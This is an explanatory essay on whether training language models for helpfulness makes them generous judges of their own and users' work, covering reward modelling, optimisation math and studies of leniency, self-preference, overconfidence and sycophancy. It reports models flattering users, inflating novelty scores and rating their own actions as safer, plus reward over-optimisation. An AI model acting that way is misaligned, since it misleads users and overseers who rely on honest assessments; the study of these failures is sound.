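# Does training language models to be helpful make them overrate their own work and its novelty?

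## How models are trained to be helpful and then used as judges

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies make chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training such a model further, rewarding it for responses that people prefer. People then ask these assistants to judge whether an essay works, which of two programs is better, or whether a research idea is new, and often the assistant produced what it is judging.

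The AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, is a good example because its developers published what the model wrote. The system's prompts describe the language model as an ambitious PhD student and instruct it to propose an experiment, then rate the idea's novelty from 1 to 10 while being "cautious and realistic". The paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), includes a run in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed experiments on grokking, in which a small network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. The model's fourth idea was to add noise to the training inputs, and it rated the idea's novelty 9 out of 10. Of the first 45 ideas in the run, 28 got a 9, 16 got an 8 and one got a 7. The seed idea that the developers supplied as an example had a novelty rating of 4.

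These scores don't prove that the model overrates its ideas, because a score is too high only relative to an independent judgement, but there are signs that some are too high. After the rating, the system has the same model search a database of academic papers for work that overlaps with the idea. After this search, the model labelled three of the 45 ideas as not novel, although it had scored them 8, 9 and 9. The developers acknowledge that the model can overestimate an idea's interestingness, feasibility or novelty. As a rough guide to how experts use such a scale, the researchers who rated a different set of model-written ideas for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) gave them a mean novelty score of 5.64 out of 10.

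Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the AI Scientist with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. The system labelled all ten of its ideas novel, including micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a known technique. It then wrote papers on the seven experiments that ran (two of them on seed ideas from the testers), but its own reviewing component recommended rejecting all seven. The prompts may explain part of this difference, since the reviewer is instructed to give bad scores when unsure. However, the instructions for the novelty search also ask for a harsh critic, and the system still labelled every idea novel. Beel and colleagues attribute this failure to shallow keyword matching, which is unrelated to any tendency to please users.

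Both of those models are old by now, but the practice continues. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reuses the AI Scientist's idea prompts, including the self-rating. Newer evidence on the scores is mixed. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that model judges rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts preferred the questions pursued in real papers. In *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), six newer models were given each idea with its related work and mostly avoided the extremes of a five-point scale.

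Rewarding a model for helpful answers could make it a generous judge, especially of its own work, because praise is pleasant to receive and raters may well reward it. But a score of 9 out of 10 could also come from a poor literature search, or from how people use ten-point scales in the text the model learned from. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what the training rewards.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

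In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed a neural network a huge amount of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whatever actually comes next. The resulting base model continues documents. If the document is a question, the model may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts with good replies, written by people or other models, and train the network to reproduce those replies. OpenAI included this stage when training InstructGPT, but Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic skipped it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and relied on reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make a program's rewarded behaviour more frequent.

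Then developers collect comparisons. In the Anthropic study, some crowdworkers chatted with a model and asked for help with any text-based task, such as answering a question, editing a document or discussing a plan. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the "more helpful and honest" one. Bai and colleagues deliberately left "helpful" undefined and let the workers follow their own intuitions. They only spot-checked how well the workers wrote, and did not filter workers by the quality of their choices.

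Human choices are too slow and expensive to consult at every step of training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians first used to rank competitors from paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

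The sigmoid function, σ, converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.5 and response B a score of 1.5. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices that raters made. The formula can also be used to convert a preference rate into a difference in reward. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers preferred their best model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.28.

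The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave each prediction unchanged. A reward model therefore learns which of two replies people prefer, but the comparisons contain no information about whether either reply was good in absolute terms. This stage of training doesn't directly teach a model to give a mark out of ten, because that is an absolute judgement.

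In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In its standard form, the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the starting model. The developers choose β to set how strongly this movement is penalized.

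The penalty is used because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for the raters. In his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert explains the problem with an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used one large reward model in place of true human preferences, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised language models against the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. The two models' scores matched until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. Lambert calls the KL penalty the main way to limit this problem in practice.

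The stages from the comparisons onwards make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both are forms of preference training. Developers usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage. Anyone with access to the checkpoints can ask the model to judge the same work before and after a stage and compare the verdicts.

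### Rewards that do not come from people

Preference is a poor guide to whether a proof is correct. For mathematics and programming, developers can use a verifiable reward, which a program assigns by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. An appealing style does not raise this reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference rewards as applicable to almost any task but potentially opaque, and verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a machine can check.

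Another model can take the rater's place. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two responses using a written list of principles, and its choices supply the training signal. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a more recent, related method, rubric rewards, as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with a checkable answer. A rubric splits the quality of a response into explicit criteria, a model judges each one, and a formula combines the results into one number. The drawback is that the method depends strongly on the judging model.

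*RubricHub* (2026) combines these two kinds of reward into one. A language model decides whether a response meets the criteria that concern meaning, and a fixed rule decides those that a program can check. Each criterion scores 0 or 1, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. If one criterion has weight 3 and another has weight 1, a response that meets only the first gets a reward of 0.75.

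Current models seem to learn from such a mixture, though the public evidence is partly second-hand. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* cites technical reports from 2025 and 2026, including those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that rubrics, model-written judgements and programmatic checks all matter in large-scale training. How much weight each carries in a given commercial model is mostly unknown outside the company that trained it. The mixture also makes the causal question harder to answer, because a model that has learned from human preferences, unit tests and another model's opinions has had no single "helpfulness training" that could explain its verdicts.

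### Three jobs for a model that judges

The most familiar use of a model as a judge is having it review its own answer within a conversation. A user asks an assistant for a business plan and then asks how good the plan is, or a research system such as the AI Scientist has a model grade the idea it has just written. Beel and colleagues found that the AI Scientist's true-or-false novelty label affected what it did next, but its numerical novelty score did not. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* that most systems of this type include a novelty check, which determines which ideas get computing time and human attention.

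Models also score work by people and other systems. The AI Scientist team built an Automated Reviewer to compare papers written by different models. A model writes five reviews of a paper and then, acting as a conference's area chair, decides whether to accept it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this reviewer on 1,000 conference papers with known outcomes. The reviewer's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 0.69. Human reviewers scored 0.66 in an earlier study of how consistently they agree.

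Despite those similar figures, the Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers tend to make opposite errors. The Automated Reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, against 17% for the humans, and rejected 17% of the accepted papers, against 52% for the humans. At these rates, it would accept about 58% of a pool from which the conference accepted 35%. The human figures come from a different conference with its own acceptance rate, so the comparison is loose, but the Automated Reviewer clearly accepts more papers than the conference did. This matters less for ranking models by the papers they write, which was Yamada and colleagues' purpose, because adding the same bonus to every paper doesn't change their order. The ranking fails only if the bonus depends on who wrote the paper.

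The reviewer is sometimes too harsh. The 2024 version, running on GPT-4o, rejected nine of the ten human-written papers that Beel and colleagues gave it, four of which human reviewers had accepted. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reviewer, scores were so high that the developers had to set the acceptance threshold at 8, although the average accepted paper at a leading conference gets about 6 from human reviewers. Sonnet was overrating papers it had not written, so a preference for its own writing cannot fully explain the 9s it gave.

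The third job is supplying scores that feed back into training. Reward models do this, and so do models that grade responses against a rubric. In one experiment, *Rubricon* (2026) trains a model with nine billion parameters on 1,204 health questions and tests it on 500 others. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite grades the responses both in training and in the final test. The test uses criteria that experts wrote, which is a real safeguard. Still, if the grader favours, say, confident phrasing, training will push the model towards it and the model's test score will rise as a result. An overly generous grade matters more in training than in a conversation, because it can change how the model answers everyone instead of misleading one user.

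### What "incentive" can mean

A model in use has no literal incentive to praise its own work. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "9", its parameters were fixed, no reward followed, and a 3 would have brought no penalty. Any rewards that shaped its answer had come earlier, during training.

The word is still useful as shorthand for what training selected. If raters tended to choose warm and confident responses, optimisation made such responses more likely, and the tendency can persist long after the rewards stop. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is an example. By Lambert's account of OpenAI's own analysis, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the main rewards. The updated model endorsed nearly anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it within three days. The model flattered users because training had already selected that behaviour,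 even though it gained nothing from flattering any particular user.

In the other sense, the incentive is a literal reward for the verdict itself. This happens when developers reward a judge in training for agreeing with a known answer, or when a model's self-assigned grade counts towards its own reward. Judges can also be trained without a reward. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning to teach small models to reproduce GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts on rubric criteria, with the aim of using them as reward models. Such a judge learns GPT-4o's biases along with its sound judgments, since the researchers also measure it by its agreement with GPT-4o.

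Ordinary preference training can slip from the first sense into the second. The crowdworkers in the Anthropic study could ask for help with a document or a plan, and some of them presumably asked what the model thought of it. Those workers would then have seen two assessments of the same draft side by side, and training would have rewarded the one they chose. They were judging opinions they had asked for themselves, with no test result or expert panel to check them against.

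## Five ways a judgement can be too generous

An expert panel's mean score or a test result can serve as a reference judgement, and the gap between it and an evaluator's score is the excess:

excess = evaluator's score − reference judgement

A single overly high rating isn't enough to tell why the evaluator was too generous. It may be generous to everyone, generous to its own work, or generous because the user seemed to hope for praise. Each of these biases needs its own test.

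### Leniency and self-preference

In an invented example, a model rates research ideas on a ten-point scale, and experts rate the same ideas. The model wrote some of them and other authors wrote the rest, but the prompt doesn't identify the authors.

| | Model's mean score | Experts' mean score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own ideas | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Others' ideas | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

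Leniency is the mean excess on others' work, which is 0.8 here. Self-preference is the mean excess on the model's own work minus leniency, or 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6.

There are two tempting shortcuts, and both give the wrong answer. Comparing the model's two scores gives 0.4, which is too low because the experts thought its own ideas were slightly worse. Comparing the model with the experts on its own ideas alone gives 1.4, which is too high because it includes the 0.8 that everybody gets. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, trace both mistakes in earlier research and propose a regression instead. Leaving out its terms for the scoring criterion and for models from the same family, it is

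evaluator's score = δ + β × reference + γ × own + error

where "own" is 1 for the evaluator's own work and 0 for everything else. The constant δ captures a general offset, β measures how steeply the scores rise with quality, and γ is self-preference.

The subtraction in the invented example assumes that β is 1. If β were 0.5, the scores for others' ideas would imply δ = 6.0 − 0.5 × 5.2 = 3.4. The model's own ideas should then score 3.4 + 0.5 × 5.0 = 5.9 on its scale, and self-preference would be 0.5 instead of 0.6. The other 0.1 would come from the squeezed scale, which raises weaker work's scores relative to stronger work's, whoever wrote it.

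If a judge squeezes the scale, its leniency also depends on how good the idea is. The same judge would give 4.4 to an idea worth 2 and 7.4 to an idea worth 8, so it would be generous to the first and harsh to the second. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which model evaluators crowded their scores towards the middle. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for the same pattern in English school essays that two trained people had each scored. He sorted the essays by one person's scores and compared the models' scores with the other person's, so that one rater's errors could not create the pattern. The models squeezed the scale on two of the four essay sets, showed no such effect on the third and stretched it on the fourth.

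If a judge scores everything two points higher than the experts do, its leniency is 2, its self-preference is 0, and its scores correlate perfectly with theirs. Correlation is a popular way to choose a judge, but it cannot detect this bias. In Sunkavalli's study, twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, and their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average, for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to 189 points below it, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eleven of the twelve were harsher than the human reference, so not all models used as judges are lenient.

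A pass-or-fail judge is lenient if it wrongly passes a larger share of failures than it wrongly fails of successes. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether a software agent has completed a task on a computer. The best judges were balanced, but most leaned towards passing. Passing an incomplete task was every judge's most common error and made up two-thirds of all errors. The verdicts depended more on the agent's own account of its actions than on the screenshots, which suggests that the leniency came more from accepting the agent's claims than from a tendency to be generous.

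An average difference close to zero can also hide leniency toward some systems. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a Gemini 3 model rated AI counselling systems and differed from one human rater by −0.022 points on average. It scored two of the systems slightly higher than the human did and another 0.17 points lower. Studies should therefore break leniency down by whose work the evaluator judged.

### Preferring your own answer because it is better

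A strong model will often choose its own answer over a weaker model's, and it will often be right to. This is justified self-preference, and it isn't a bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separate it from the unjustified kind by using mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions with known answers. They keep the cases in which exactly one of two answers is correct, and then calculate two proportions:

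justified share = P(own answer is right | judge chose its own answer)

harmful propensity = P(judge chose its own answer | own answer is wrong)

A model can score high on both measures. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer, but when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. The first figure is high partly because the model seldom made mistakes. Someone who used it to choose between answers would do well overall but badly on the problems where a second opinion was most useful.

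Even the 86% isn't all favouritism. A model that got a problem wrong may simply be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ask the judge again. They count only the difference:

self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

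Both terms have the same competing answer, which is correct. This control removed most of the self-preference reported from four earlier test designs. The subtraction is the same as in the invented example, but with probabilities instead of scores.

Essays and research ideas have no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead look for pairs of equally good responses. Two other models score every response from 0 to 10, and a pair counts as equal if the average scores differ by at most 0.25. The researchers measure how often a judge picks its own response from such pairs, then subtract a baseline from pairs that contain none of its responses. Because a judge that chose at random would appear unbiased, they first require the judge to pick the better response in at least 80% of pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more.

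The method's weak point is that it relies on two scoring models to decide which responses are equally good. If they underrate a style that both human readers and the judge favour, the judge's sound choices will look like self-preference. Three experts who grouped responses by quality agreed with the method's equal-or-unequal labels 80% of the time on deliberately difficult cases, which is decent but leaves room for this error. Human references have a similar problem. Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that if a judge favours long answers more than people do, their regression can wrongly count this as self-preference, or hide real self-preference if the judge writes short answers.

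### Self-attribution bias

Tests of self-preference compare different pieces of work, which may not be equally good. Tests of self-attribution bias avoid this problem by keeping the work the same and changing only its apparent author. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) show a model a piece of code or a proposed action in the user's turn of a chat transcript and ask for a rating. They then show it the same work in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just produced it, and ask again.

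self-attribution bias = score in the assistant's turn − score in the user's turn

For ratings of risk the sign flips, because a lower risk is the more favourable verdict.

Where the work appears in the transcript affects the model's rating much more than a label saying who wrote it. When the work stayed in the user's turn, telling the model "you wrote this" or naming another author typically moved its average risk rating by less than half a point out of ten. A test that only adds such a label could therefore miss the bias.

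This bias can appear without self-preference. In one of the experiments, the actions came from a prepared set of scenarios involving scam emails and similar hazards, not from the evaluators. Placing those actions in the assistant's turn still shifted some models' risk ratings. Self-preference can also occur alone, since a judge that compares anonymous answers in a fresh conversation may favour its own because of the style. The biases interact, however. Khullar and colleagues found the largest shifts when the model had produced the work, so they suspect that some form of recognition is involved.

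### Overconfidence and calibration error

Overconfidence concerns the probability that a model attaches to an answer, and not the quality it sees in a piece of work. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition from psychology:

overconfidence = mean stated confidence − share of answers that are right

This measure of overconfidence applies only to answers that can be right or wrong. It can apply to "I am 95% sure that nobody has published this", but not to a novelty rating of 9. Overconfidence also doesn't imply leniency, since a reviewer who says they are 95% certain that a good paper is bad is both overconfident and harsh.

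*MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions from many languages and cultures, shows that models can be overconfident even when there is no work to praise or user to please. Most of the tested models were right on only 20–50% of the questions for which they reported more than 90% confidence.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its results, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). As *CALIBER* (2026) sets it out, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

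ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The vertical bars discard the sign, so an ECE of 0.2 could come from a model with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, or from one with 70% confidence and 90% accuracy. Any unsigned error is ambiguous in the same way. If a model's scores differ from the experts' by one point on average, they may all be a point higher or all a point lower. Testing whether training makes models overrate their work therefore requires a signed error.

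The signed average also has a flaw, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. Suppose a model answers half of the questions with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and answers the other half with 60% confidence and gets 80% right. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so its overconfidence is zero, although its ECE is 0.2. *V-ECE* (2026) solves this by splitting the error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, each 0.1 in this example. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports such a mixture in real models, which tended to be overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on some easy sets.

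Calibration also doesn't ensure that confidence is informative, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. A model that always says 60% and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

### Sycophancy

To isolate sycophancy, hold the work fixed and change what the user appears to want.

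sycophancy = score when the user signals a wish for praise − score when the user signals nothing

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked an assistant to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again after adding a sentence such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the argument". Another model judged which comments were more positive.

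*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini. Ignoring ties, the feedback became more positive in 95% of comparisons when the user claimed to like the work, 80% when the user claimed to have written it, and only 2% when the user claimed to dislike it. If these claims had no effect, each figure would be about 50%. A user's opinion might be weak evidence of a poem's quality, but it can hardly justify a swing from 2% to 95%.

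Sycophancy is a bias towards the user's view, so it makes a judge too harsh when the user wants criticism. It also takes different forms, which don't always increase together. When Naveed and Fain instructed the model to agree and validate, it abandoned correct answers under pressure far more often, but its feedback depended no more than before on whether the user liked the work. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels whether each user's claim is valid to keep its grader from penalising such agreement.

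A sycophantic judge might rate drafts accurately by default but praise any draft the user claims to have written. It has no self-preference, because it favours the user's work, not its own, and it would show no leniency in a test with anonymous drafts. But most people who ask a chat assistant about a draft probably wrote it, so a study of ordinary conversations would find that the judge overrates nearly everything. Only repeating the question without the claim of authorship would show that the judge is sycophantic rather than lenient.

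### When each bias does harm

Uniform leniency doesn't change a ranking, as with the Automated Reviewer, until scores reach the top of the scale. On a ten-point scale, a judge that adds two points would give 10 to ideas worth 8 and 9 alike. Uniform leniency does more damage when there is a fixed pass mark. If the pass mark is 6, the same judge would approve every idea worth 4 or more.

Sunkavalli measured the same kind of damage from a judge that is too harsh. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. He estimated the model's average error from 100 essays with human scores and corrected for it. This reduced the wrongly failed essays to 10% of the set, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed, because correcting the average doesn't remove disagreements about particular essays. Changing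 the judging model can also distort comparisons over time. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points.

Self-preference distorts rankings that include the judge's own work. In the invented example, the experts rate the other authors' ideas 0.2 points higher, while the model rates its own 0.4 points higher. Self-attribution bias matters most when a model approves its own actions, such as merging code or sending an email. Developers can easily miss it if they test the model on a fixed set of examples from other sources. Overconfidence does harm when the stated probability determines whether anyone checks the answer. Sycophancy harms users who want an honest opinion, especially those who have already revealed which opinion they hope for.

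### What the helpfulness hypothesis predicts

If raters reward pleasant and confident answers, training on their preferences would produce three of the biases. Models would become lenient because raters would prefer encouraging assessments, whoever had done the work. Raters would also prefer confident phrasing, which could make the probabilities that a model states overconfident too. Sycophancy follows most directly, because the rater is often the user whose views the answer flatters.

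To cause self-preference, preference training would have to do more than reward praise in general. It might, for example, give the model one set of tastes that it uses both to write and to judge, so that its own writing suits it best. A general reward for praise would raise the 6.4 and the 6.0 in the invented example by the same amount, leaving the self-preference of 0.6 unchanged.

Helpfulness training could explain self-attribution bias only if raters favour assistants that stand by their earlier turns. Training could also plausibly push the other way. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users said they doubted its answer. Training that rewards agreement could therefore make a model defend its work when the user is satisfied but disown it when the user has doubts.

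## The argument that rewarding helpfulness produces generous judges

The case that helpfulness training inflates a model's verdicts has four premises:

1. Raters and reward models favour agreeable, assured and encouraging responses more than accuracy warrants.
2. Optimisation amplifies this preference.
3. A verdict on a piece of work is itself a response from the same model.
4. The habit of pleasing carries over to settings where there is no user to please.

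If all four premises are true, the model's evaluations are inflated, but the premises don't establish by how much. If the preference is weak and only part of the habit carries over, the inflation could be too small to matter.

### What raters reward

Much of the interest in premise 1 goes back to a 2023 feedback experiment by Sharma and colleagues. The five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to shift their feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions towards the user's stated attitude. All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic.

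They sampled 15,000 pairs of responses and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression then estimated how each feature affected the worker's choice. It predicted unseen choices correctly 71% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

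Raters like accuracy as well as agreement, and responses that agree with the user are often accurate. If most users who make a claim are right, raters who choose the agreeing response may be choosing it because it is true. The validity labels in *From Preference Data to Personalization* separate these cases. A Gemini model graded how far each response agreed with the user. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the response that agreed more and subtracted the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less. A gap of zero means raters had no overall preference for agreement.

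The comparisons came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, users of Chatbot Arena (a public site where people vote on two models' answers), and Community Alignment (a dataset with annotators in five countries).

| User's claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
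| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The two middle rows are the closest to judging whether somebody's draft is good. The crowdworkers and the Arena voters favoured agreement most when the user was right, but they also favoured it when nobody could verify the claim. The Community Alignment annotators didn't favour agreement with unverifiable claims. This supports a modest version of premise 1 for some groups of raters.

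The overall preference is also small. Setting ties aside, Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.35 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Some of that difference presumably reflects other merits of the agreeable responses.

Who does the rating probably matters. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that raters who wrote the prompt favour agreement most, because they may share any misconception in it. They haven't tested this, but it would apply directly to a model's verdict on a draft, since the person asking has often written the draft.

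Models now do some of the rating, and they may choose flattering answers more often than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers to 100 opinionated questions, in which one answer flattered the user and the other was otherwise similar. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and reward models chose it at roughly the same rate. But when GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as evaluators, they chose it about 75–85% of the time, a bias that the human raters in this experiment did not show.

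Newer reward models seem to do better. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all five of the reward models tested showed a bias towards answers that the user had suggested, but the four recent ones did much better than the older one. (Reward models also tend to favour stated confidence, which is the "assured" part of premise 1.)

Clicks from ordinary users are another kind of rating. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew combined the use of these clicks with other changes, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

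Users in a small trial liked the new version of GPT-4o, while some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the version based on the users' response. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces part of the company's first statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Judgments of users' work seem especially prone to this problem, because someone who is told that their business plan is excellent can click thumbs-up at once but may need a year to find out that it isn't.

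This account supports premise 1 for user feedback, but it counts against a sweeping version of the premise, because the company's usual reward had restrained sycophancy until the update weakened that reward's influence. The account is also the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't include an experiment that removes only the user feedback.

Even raters who don't want flattery can reward a bad answer because they don't notice that it is bad. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human raters. However, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* describes serious bugs in the set-up. In one task, the model usually saw too little of a story to answer questions about it, so it could learn only to sound right. After the reviewers fixed this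 and used a newer model, training raised accuracy in the one setting they repeated. They accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in practice, but they doubt that the 2024 paper shows the same for paid annotators.

### How optimisation amplifies a preference

Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal solution to the maximisation problem in preference training, ignoring the limits of real networks and algorithms. If b stands for 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty, a larger b means stronger optimisation, and the solution is

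new probability = starting probability × exp(b × r) / Z

where r is the reward of the response. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it equals the average of exp(b × r) over the starting model's responses.

Now let g be 1 for a response that praises the work and 0 for one that criticises it, and let E stand for an average over the starting model's responses. The rate of praise is E[g] before training and E[g × exp(b × r)] / Z afterwards. Since Z = E[exp(b × r)], the difference is

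change in praise = (E[g × exp(b × r)] − E[g] × E[exp(b × r)]) / Z = Cov(g, exp(b × r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. When b is small, exp(b × r) is close to 1 + b × r and Z is close to 1. Adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, so

change in praise ≈ b × Cov(g, r)

To a first approximation, then, a behaviour becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with the reward under the starting model. For a yes-or-no behaviour with a starting rate of p, the covariance has a simple form:

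Cov(g, r) = p × (1 − p) × (mean reward of praise − mean reward of criticism)

Suppose a model praises mediocre drafts half the time and criticises them the other half, and praise earns 0.5 more reward. Criticism then has a weight of 1 and praise has a weight of exp(0.5 × b). At b = 1 the weight of praise is 1.65, so its share is 1.65 / 2.65, or 62%. At b = 4 the weight is 7.39 and the share is 88%. The approximation gives 62.5% at b = 1, which is close, but 100% at b = 4, which is too high because it only works for weak optimisation.

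By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.5 means that raters choose praise over criticism 62% of the time. At b = 1, the model praises drafts at the same rate. At b = 4, it praises them far more often than raters would choose praise, which is the amplification claimed in premise 2. Even the difference of 0.35 from Anthropic's crowdworkers would raise the rate of praise from 50% to about 80% at b = 4.

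The reward also has less effect on a model that rarely praises mediocre drafts to begin with, because the factor p × (1 − p) is then small. If the starting model praises only 2% of them, the same reward difference raises the figure to 3% at b = 1 and 13% at b = 4.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the direction of the change doesn't always follow what raters prefer in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten flattering replies are mild, and raters choose each of these over honest criticism 60% of the time. The other tenth are absurd, and raters choose them only 1% of the time. Relative to criticism, the average reward of flattery is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so very weak optimisation would make flattery slightly rarer. But if the starting model flatters half the time, flattery rises to 57% at b = 1, because training almost eliminates the absurd replies and makes the mild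 ones more common.

The researchers tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsements had the higher average score and fell on those where corrections did.

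This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show that optimisation always makes models more agreeable. The reward was higher for the correction on most prompts, yet a checkpoint trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than the corresponding checkpoint before RLHF.

The effects on Claude 2 were similarly mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that its feedback became more sycophantic during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before that training began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. When they used the same reward model to select the best of up to 32 responses from another model, sycophancy fell on two of their three measures.

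### Rewards that pull the other way

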